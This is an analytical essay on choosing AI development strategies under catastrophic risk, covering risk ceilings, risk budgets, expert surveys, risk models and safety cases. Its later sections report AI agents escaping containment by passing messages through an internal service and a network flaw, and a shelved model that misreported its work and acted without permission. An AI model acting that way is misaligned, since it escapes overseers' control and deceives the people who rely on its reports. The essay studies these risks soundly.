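Any numerical limit can permit one plan and rule out another whose risk is almost the same. Suppose one plan has a 10.1% risk of catastrophe and is worth 100 if it goes well, and another has a 9.9% risk and is worth 50. A 10% limit rules out the first plan, so people give up half the benefit to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The second plan has the higher expected value only if catastrophe is more than about 220 times as bad as the best outcome is good.

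Defenders of a limit can point out that the law often draws such lines. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but a fixed limit is easier to enforce and harder to argue with. The same could be true of a limit for AI developers. This is a good defence of a limit as a practical rule, but it doesn't show that anything changes morally at 10%. Someone who treats catastrophe as a very large cost could also accept the rule because it leads to better decisions overall.

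Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms creates a different problem. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Someone who maximises expected lives should then prefer that reduction to saving 9,000 people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because a far-fetched possibility can outweigh any ordinary good if its stakes are high enough.

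Expected-value reasoning can even imply that human survival is bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that there are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a happy Earth is close to the best possible future, but suffering gets worse the more of it there is, then a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills those systems with suffering would make survival bad in expectation.

One reply is to put an upper bound on value, so that no prize is large enough to justify pursuing an arbitrarily small chance of winning it. But the right choice today then depends on how well things have gone elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. A risk limit is simpler because people can ignore any probability below it, but many ignored risks could add up to a large one.

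The problem of fanaticism matters less for AI than it might seem, because most risk estimates in this debate aren't tiny. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. Fanaticism is a good objection to spending without limit to reduce a risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but it is not a reason to accept a risk of 10%.

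### A steep cost in place of a limit

People who weigh catastrophe against other considerations can come close to treating it as a limit by giving it a very large weight. In the worked example, increasing that weight led first to favouring pacing, and then to favouring the halt.

Another way is to give extra weight to bad outcomes, whatever their value. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for precaution than disliking unknown probabilities, and that it can support more, but not exclusive, attention to worst cases. In a simple version of her approach, a strategy with a risk p and a value B if it goes well is worth

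(1 − p)ᵏ × B

when catastrophe counts as zero. If k is 1, this is ordinary expected value. A higher k means more aversion to risk.

| k | Racing (20% risk) | Pacing (8% risk) | Halt (2% risk) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78.2 | 58.8 | Racing |
| 2 | 64 | 71.9 | 57.6 | Pacing |
| 5 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 54.2 | Pacing |
| 10 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 | Halt |

As k grows, the method approaches maximin and every value approaches zero. When k is moderate, the method gives the same answers as the ceilings, but without a sharp cutoff.

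Many people seem to favor a mixture of the two. Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how to distribute goods in a society. Most preferred the highest average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, over either the highest average alone or Rawls's priority for the worst off. This is like setting a limit on catastrophic risk, then weighing costs and benefits among the strategies that stay within it. But the experiments were about income, and a popular rule isn't necessarily a rational one.

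A steep cost and a limit can still favor different strategies when the benefits are very large. With k at 10, racing would score highest if its value rose from 100 to about 457, whereas a 10% limit would exclude it at any value. People who think consent or rights matter will prefer the limit for that reason, while those who think a great enough benefit could justify the risk will see this as the limit's main fault.

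The two approaches can also disagree about plans that are below the limit. Suppose two plans have risks of 9% and 1%, and would be worth 85 and 80 if they went well. Both pass a 10% ceiling, so people who then compare only benefits will choose the riskier plan. Weighing the risk as a cost favours the safer plan, by 79.2 to 77.4, even with k at 1. The British nuclear rule avoids this mistake by requiring operators to keep reducing risk after they have met the limit.

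## How to choose when every strategy carries substantial risk

A ceiling on the risk from each model, year or project doesn't limit the total risk from many of them. A strategy with a 1% risk of catastrophe every year has a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, over 50 years. If five independent projects each have a 5% risk, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 22.6%. A 10% ceiling would allow each year or project on its own, but would forbid both the 50-year strategy and the set of five projects if it applied to their total risk.

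### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden programme

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this problem to argue against moral rules that allow no exceptions. In their example, as Christian Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. He believes that one may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and he can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

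Suppose the rule forbids shooting anyone who has more than a 10% chance of being innocent, and each skier has a 9% chance. The marksman may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or 17.2%, so shooting both breaks the rule. A very good marksman could also kill both with a single bullet, and it would be strange if the rule forbade that but allowed killing them with two separate shots.

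Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and ignoring the total risk. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers even with one bullet, because there are still two choices. But if the only possible shot hits both, there is just one choice, and the rule forbids it because the risk is 17.2%. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. The rule would also be easy to exploit in AI development, because a company could get a dangerous project approved by dividing it into small enough steps.

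Another defence applies the limit to the risk that each person faces. That can work for criminal courts, where each wrongful conviction mostly harms different people. It doesn't help with human extinction, because every project endangers the same eight billion people, so the risks to each person add up.

The more natural fix is a risk budget, a single limit on the total risk of all the steps. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that a budget would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if each conviction had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, a million convictions would include about 100 mistakes. The objection is weaker for AI because it isn't absurd to forbid a programme that would almost certainly end in extinction.

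Huemer's other objection is harder to answer. If a risk budget counts everyone's actions, a jury needs stronger evidence to convict because other juries have already taken risks. If it counts only each person's own actions, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury.

### Who shares out the budget

AI developers would face the same difficulty. With a total risk budget of 10%, five independent projects could each take about 2.1%. If a sixth joined, each share would fall to about 1.7%, and the original five would have to make their systems safer even though nothing about them had changed. If shares instead went to whoever came first, a reckless project that took 8% would leave about 2.2% for everyone else. A careful latecomer might then have to stop while the reckless project continued.

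Future generations need a share of the risk budget too. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future". If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would survive for 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A generation can justify using most of the budget on superintelligence only if it leaves later generations much safer.

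Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI. They think regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process, and that companies should state their own tolerance until then. Few companies have come close to doing so. Stelling and colleagues scored almost all of them below 10% on this point, and Meta scored highest, at 22%.

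A budget would also have to cover different kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' policies usually accept or reject risks one at a time, and often don't say how to judge the total. Other industries sometimes let one risk rise if another falls by at least as much. Under that rule, a halt that made lock-in more likely would be acceptable if it reduced the risk of losing control by at least as much. Whether people should accept that trade depends on how bad they think each outcome is, so even a budget involves weighing harms against each other. Huemer would go further and drop absolute limits, so that a 9% risk of harm counts 9% as much as certain harm.

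### When nothing passes

Sometimes no available strategy stays within the risk budget. In the example where racing has a 20% risk, pacing 8% and a halt 2%, none meets a budget of 1%. Refusing to choose doesn't help, because developers would probably keep racing.

One fallback is to choose the strategy with the lowest risk, which is the halt. But then benefits matter only if a strategy passes, and this can produce odd reversals. Suppose one plan has a 1.1% risk and is worth 10 if it goes well, and another has a 1.2% risk and is worth 90. Both are too risky to pass, so people choose the first. If engineers reduced both risks by 0.3 percentage points, both would pass and people would choose the second, even though the difference in risk had not changed.

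People could also raise the ceiling. A ceiling of 2% would lead them to choose the halt and one of 10% would lead them to choose pacing, so they would set the number already knowing which strategy it would lead to. That gives up the main advantage of fixing a limit in advance. It also weakens the incentive to find a safer strategy, since developers can expect regulators to relax any limit that nobody meets.

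Weighing all three strategies without the risk limit uses more of the information, but it could favour racing, which carries 20 times the permitted risk. Anyone who thought the limit protected people's right not to be endangered would have to explain why that right no longer applies when it is hard to respect.

The last fallback is to prefer whichever strategy keeps the most choices open. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" so that people can restrain AI if they find stronger evidence that safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His proposal is similar to Barnett and Scher's off switch. Keeping choices open favours a halt over racing, because people can end a halt but may be unable to undo a superintelligence.

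Waiting can also eliminate options. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of a proposed slowdown deal between the US and China, warns that a badly run pause could use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals. More chips might also accumulate during the pause, which would make development faster and more dangerous afterwards. If so, pacing development could leave people with more useful choices than a halt that soon collapsed. A country that insists on keeping every option open also gives up some of the benefits of commitment, since rivals may not trust it.

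### Agreeing on a direction

People who can't agree on how to rank strategies may still agree on which direction policy should move. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political or moral position, and the arrow shows how someone who holds that position should change their policy if superintelligence is coming.

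They give the example of economic equality. Someone who gives it emphasis X now should give it emphasis f(X) in a world approaching superintelligence. The function f might add the same amount for everyone, in which case socialists and libertarians would still disagree about equality but would both care about it more. The approach works only if f has some pattern like this. Without one, f would be a "lookup table" with a separate answer for every starting point.

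In the three-strategy example, if the best outcome is valued at 100, anyone who values catastrophe between about −323 and −15 would prefer pacing to both racing and the halt. People within that range can therefore agree on pacing even if they disagree about how bad catastrophe would be.

The approach is less useful when it favors opposing changes. Bostrom and colleagues think the prospect of superintelligence strengthens the case for safety work, but also for reaching the benefits soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. Those aims conflict over how fast to develop AI. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two countries more reason to attack the other, they wouldn't recommend that both put more emphasis on attacking. An argument for racing that works equally well for every country could be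 excluded for the same reason.

Even if everyone agrees on which direction to move, they still have to decide how far to go, and a partial move can be worse than none. For example, a treaty that stopped only the most careful developers would be a step towards a halt, but it might raise the total risk.

### Doing tolerably in many futures

Scenario planning tests each strategy in several possible futures without first deciding which is most likely. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a medical example from Frank Jackson that illustrates why this can be sensible. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will probably relieve it without curing it. One of the other two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The first drug is almost certainly not the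 best of the three, but it is the only reasonable choice.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, combines three timelines for human-level AI (about five years, about 20 years, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty for making it safe, which gives nine futures. The number grows quickly as planners add more questions. One study of European competition law had 486 combinations, so it examined each factor separately. That can hide important interactions. For instance, early AI might be good news if safety is easy but terrible if it is hard. Another study had more than 15 million combinations and used expert forecasts to reduce them to four, so those four are only as reliable as the forecasts.

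*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends testing AI policies against hundreds of plausible futures to find where they fail. A common measure for comparing the results is regret, the difference between what a strategy achieves in some future and what the best strategy would have achieved there. Climate researchers already use this measure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of an economic climate model to look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the main alternative, maximin, which chooses the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, as often too conservative.

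The table below applies both methods to the three strategies. Each cell gives the expected value, followed by the regret in brackets. Catastrophe is valued at −100, and the risks for each future are invented. The middle row uses the original risks. If safety is easy, racing has a 2% risk, while pacing and the halt each have a 1% risk. If safety is hard, the risks are 70% for racing, 30% for pacing and 5% for the halt.

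| How hard safety is | Racing | Pacing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96 (0) | 83.2 (12.9) | 58.4 (37.6) |
| Medium | 60 (10.2) | 70.2 (0) | 56.8 (13.4) |
| Hard | −40 (92) | 29.5 (22.5) | 52 (0) |

The halt has the best worst case, at 52. Pacing has the smallest maximum regret, at 22.5, because it is never very far behind the best strategy. But if the planners had left out the bottom row as too unlikely, racing would have had the smallest maximum regret, at 10.2. Scenario planning therefore doesn't fully avoid probabilities, since somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

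Listing the conditions a plan depends on can reveal that it would work in only one future. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of success. If every condition had an equally good and independent backup, the chance would rise to 92%.

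### A safe strategy that may never happen

The chance that anyone will adopt a strategy can also change the choice. Suppose a campaign for the halt has a 5% chance of success, a campaign for pacing has a 60% chance, and developers race if the campaign fails. The total risks are

Halt: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%

Pacing: 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 20% = 12.8%

The halt is much safer than pacing, but campaigning for it is a much worse choice. The halt's chance of adoption would have to reach 40% for the two campaigns to be equally good.

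The answer changes if people can try for a halt first and fall back on pacing:

| If the campaign for a halt fails | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Pacing still has a 60% chance | 12.3% |
| Pacing has only a 30% chance | 15.7% |
| Developers race, with a 20% risk | 19.1% |
| Developers race more recklessly, with a 23% risk | 22.0% |

In the top row, trying for the halt first beats campaigning only for pacing. But that advantage disappears if a failed campaign for the halt lowers pacing's chance by more than about five percentage points, perhaps by making moderate limits look like part of an extreme agenda. A failed campaign could also raise pacing's chance, if governments saw pacing as the reasonable compromise. Convergence Analysis suggests the opposite order, starting with a more achievable plan and using the time gained to prepare a lasting one.

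Nobody controls a whole campaign, so a single campaigner should instead compare how much their own effort would raise each strategy's chance of adoption. If developers race whenever a campaign fails, each extra percentage point in the halt's chance of adoption reduces risk by 0.18 points, and each extra point in pacing's chance reduces it by 0.12. A campaigner should therefore work on the halt if their effort would raise its chance by at least two-thirds as much as it would raise pacing's, even if the halt is unlikely to be adopted.

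A strategy's chance of adoption can also change. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If everyone dismissed a halt because it had a 5% chance of adoption, nobody would prepare the inspections and treaties it needs, and the chance would probably stay low.

Governments could also adopt a strategy and then abandon it. In a post, one co-author of Plan A gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out the plan well for ten years, 50% with a crude slowdown and 20% with no slowdown. The post also cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a breakdown left the world no better off than without a slowdown, the chance of a great future would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or 57.5%, which is still far better than 20%. All of these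 figures rest on personal judgements.

Plan A's designers have prepared for its collapse. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that the US build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would be close to its rival and hard to defend, so if the deal failed, the owner would probably destroy them, and neither side could use them to race. Both governments would have to accept that they might lose an enormous investment.

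Such precautions could matter more than winning extra support. Suppose a pacing deal has a 60% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of later collapse. Suppose also that a collapse leads to a race with a 25% risk of catastrophe because of all the new chips. The total risk is 17.9%. Raising the chance of adoption to 70% would reduce it only to about 17.6%. If destroying the chips cut the risk after a collapse to 15%, the total would fall to 14.9%.

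## Can the risk be estimated well enough to apply a test?

Applying these tests to a real decision requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and published estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the chance from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Instead, they survey experts, break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each, or argue from evidence about a particular system.

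### Asking the experts

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in autumn 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. AI would therefore pass a test with a 10% risk ceiling if the test used the median, but fail if it used the mean.

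The question also had no time limit, so the answers aren't directly comparable to a yearly ceiling or to the Metaculus forecast of about 3% by 2100.

Researchers' estimates seem to depend a great deal on how the question is worded. Across several versions of the extinction question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. The effect was larger when Grace and colleagues asked about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap.

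AI researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters either. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Within about three years OpenAI had put 10,000 AI agents together to solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The researchers badly underestimated the pace of progress, but not necessarily the danger, since faster progress could speed up safety research too.

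Still, the survey is decent evidence that concern isn't confined to a fringe. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. More than half of respondents thought each of six AI-related dangers, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

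### Why they disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about the risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs".

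The respondents who were least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that any attempt to communicate the risk should start by explaining such concepts.

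That may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they are the ones who need educating. The sample is also weak, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

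A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 illustrates how much the choice of respondents matters. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Before and after the event, they asked the audience how likely extinction or similar disempowerment would be if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50% to 70%.

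These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so their 50% estimate is weak evidence of what the public thinks. In about an hour, the audience's mean estimate rose by six percentage points, more than the AI researchers' entire median estimate. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Some of the newcomers may have learned something important or been swayed by a persuasive speaker, and the survey data can't distinguish the two. Either way, estimates that change this easily are a poor basis for a risk ceiling specified to a decimal place.

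### Multiplying the chances of failure

An estimate is easier to examine if its author shows how they reached it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection, each of which faces a particular difficulty:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But companies are spending huge sums to overcome them, and AI could help to improve AI.
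- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But every competitor has a reason to continue, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. But they might compete with people for resources, and resist people's attempts to control them.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But safety methods would have to keep up with every new ability, and even short lapses could eventually add up to a disaster.

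Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability is therefore

P = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every f is 50%, P is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If every f is 90%, P is 65.6%.

| Outlook | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
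| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so their estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. This helps explain how sensible people can reach such different estimates. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless think the risk is at least 5%. Someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80%, for example, must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

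That argument is a good challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without saying which layer will hold. It is less useful for measuring the risk, because the result depends on how many layers the model has. With a 50% chance of failure at each, two layers give a 25% risk and six give 1.6%. People also find it hard to estimate each layer's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Oversight might fail half the time in general but 80% of the time when alignment has already failed, since a hostile system would be trying to evade it. Replacing the last 50% with 80% raises the moderate optimist's answer from 6.25% to 10%.

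A regulator also couldn't use this table to find the risk from next year's training runs. The model covers the next few thousand years, and its definition of "destroyed" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy.

The layers can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They want safety researchers to prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

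### What risk modellers haven't solved

Engineers have multiplied probabilities in this way for decades. A 1975 American study of reactor safety broke accidents down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and combined their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine why this is much harder for AI. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system that people use for almost anything.

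The experts didn't agree on what good practice is, which is awkward for companies in Europe, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells them to use "state of the art" methods without defining any. Each source of data has its own problems:

- Tests of AI systems indicate whether an ability exists, but not how often anyone would use it to cause harm.
- Records of real incidents often leave out whether AI was involved. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks without it.
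- Expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect properly, and experts need data from the other two sources to make informed guesses.

Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.24% of the time. If all five depend on the same skill, so that an attacker who can do one can do them all, it succeeds 30% of the time. The second estimate is more than 120 times the first, although the inputs are the same. A modeller could try to estimate how the inputs are related, but the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

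One promising method, the Bayesian network, represents these connections explicitly and updates the result when new evidence arrives. But it needs a probability for every combination of an event's causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard versions also can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving their software after an attack.

Jackson and colleagues mainly model misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, along with some kinds of loss of control. Even this unfinished science does not cover great-power war and lock-in, which weigh heavily in Barnett and Scher's ratings. The modellers make a reasonable case for continuing, because building a model forces people to state their assumptions and can show the step where a safeguard would help most, long before anyone trusts the final number.

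### Arguing that one system is safe

A developer might not need to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole if it could show that its next step is safe. It could try to show this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

Suppose a company wants its employees to use a new model. It might claim that the model won't cause a catastrophe in that setting, and divide this main claim into smaller ones, for instance that the model can't copy itself to outside computers and that monitors would catch a serious attempt in time. It would support each claim with evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out. Reviewers look for claims that don't follow and evidence that doesn't support the claim it is attached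 to. For example, they might ask whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Safety cases can take some of their probabilities from risk models. They are more demanding than capability thresholds because the developer has to explain why its safeguards are good enough. But an argument can't be more reliable than the people who check it. Suppose the estimated risk in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk is then about one in 1,000. To meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, reviewers would need a level of confidence in their own reasoning that people almost never have.

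### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI has had several occasions to use this kind of reasoning, the first being the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work separately had passed messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages, and reached the internet through it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In August it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

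On 20 September an agent working on a search task found another way out, using a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

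During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

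The same day, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

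OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's current procedure. A model passes through three stages: research, use by employees, and release. Before each move, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI assumes that alignment alone can't prevent harm, so it trains models without internet access, monitors them and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Employees then use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Containment is much less effective at that stage, so OpenAI relies more on evidence about the model's own behaviour.

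None of these decisions required OpenAI to publish a probability of catastrophe. It could see that a barrier had failed, or that one model was less honest than the last. This is encouraging for those who want workable rules, but the failures were fairly modest. A model that deceives users about its work is easier to catch than one that hides a plan from its developers. Because OpenAI sets its own standard, outsiders can't tell from the shelved release how much risk it would accept.

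### Whether anyone can make a convincing case

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues against a rule that a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. His main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under great pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to go on behaving dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

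The value of auditors' approval depends on how well they can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous. If auditors reject 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, only 1.4% of approved models are dangerous. If commercial pressure leads them to reject only 30% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, the figure is 7.6%. The public would then learn very little from an approval, but would probably feel much safer.

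Westover adds that even a perfect way of identifying dangerous releases wouldn't be enough. Someone could steal a company's methods before it released anything, and a company that waits until danger is close may find it harder to stop than it expected. This is a strong objection to reviewing only releases. It applies less to OpenAI's procedure, which also covers training and internal use, although a review of one model still might not consider what a thief could do with the company's research.

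Westover also worries that safety cases might stop development for too long, which is a little at odds with his main complaint. If nobody can make a convincing case, the rule amounts to a ban on dangerous models when auditors are strict, but hardly restrains anyone when they are lenient. He expects leniency, and the incentives he describes make that plausible, but a law could encourage strictness by stating clearly that a project stops when the evidence is inconclusive.

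The best reason to use safety cases anyway is that a company may discover a gap when it writes down its argument, and regulators learn something useful if it can't write one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, support independent reviewers, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Westover thinks risk assessment is important but objects to waiting for it, because he believes the Hugging Face incident and the companies' poor security already show that developing AI at full speed isn't safe.

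### Which tests survive a tenfold error

Safety cases might improve decisions about single models, but anyone choosing a whole strategy still has to work with estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. This uncertainty affects some tests more than others. The table reuses the worked example of racing, pacing and a halt, with catastrophe again valued at −100. The middle row uses the original risks, and the other rows show the choice if those risks were ten times too high or three times too low.

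| True risks of racing, pacing and halt | 10% ceiling, then benefits | Weighing | Lowest risk | Ceiling of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 0.8%, 0.2% | Racing | Racing | Halt | None passes |
| 20%, 8%, 2% | Pacing | Pacing | Halt | None passes |
| 60%, 24%, 6% | Halt | Halt | Halt | None passes |

A moderate ceiling and weighing are both very sensitive to the error. If the three risks keep the same proportions, weighing favours pacing only when the risk from racing is between about 12% and 43%. The AI researchers' mean of 16.2% is in that range, but their median of 5% is below it, though they weren't asked specifically about a race.

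Even optimistic estimates of the risk are far above an extremely strict limit such as Russell's, so that limit can be applied despite the weak evidence, and the result is the same whichever estimate is used. A 10% limit is nearly unusable because the estimates are too uncertain. This uncertainty doesn't prevent choosing the strategy with the lowest risk, which requires only a ranking.

The marginal test has a similar advantage. If the world's risk is 20% without a careful company and 18% with it, and both figures are ten times too high, the company still lowers the risk, from 2% to 1.8%. But the test depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Anyone who is slightly wrong about how much the company speeds up the race could conclude that it lowers the risk when it actually raises it, or the reverse.

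All of this assumes that people misjudge the risk of every strategy by the same factor, which is often false. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and expects a halt to end in war would rank the halt last, and a test that relies on the ranking couldn't settle their dispute with someone who ranks the strategies differently.

### Does uncertainty favour caution?

People draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probability estimates to justify restricting AI, because the estimates have no sound basis. Raman and colleagues would compare the top of the estimated range with a limit, so that greater uncertainty leads to stricter rules.

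Someone weighing risks for a single decision should use the average of the possible values. If they think 0.5%, 5% and 50% are equally likely to be the true risk, the average is 18.5%, well above the middle estimate of 5%. Uncertainty doesn't make a danger smaller, and a government that lets an AI race continue because the risk is unknown is also acting on a guess.

But the average depends mostly on how much weight they give the 50% estimate. If they gave it only one chance in 50 of being right, and split the rest equally between the other two, the average would be 3.7%. They can't get the right weights from the surveys. The same reasoning applies to the dangers of caution. If the risk from a halt is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%, the average is 7.4%, so uncertainty about war and lock-in counts against a halt just as uncertainty about alignment counts against racing.

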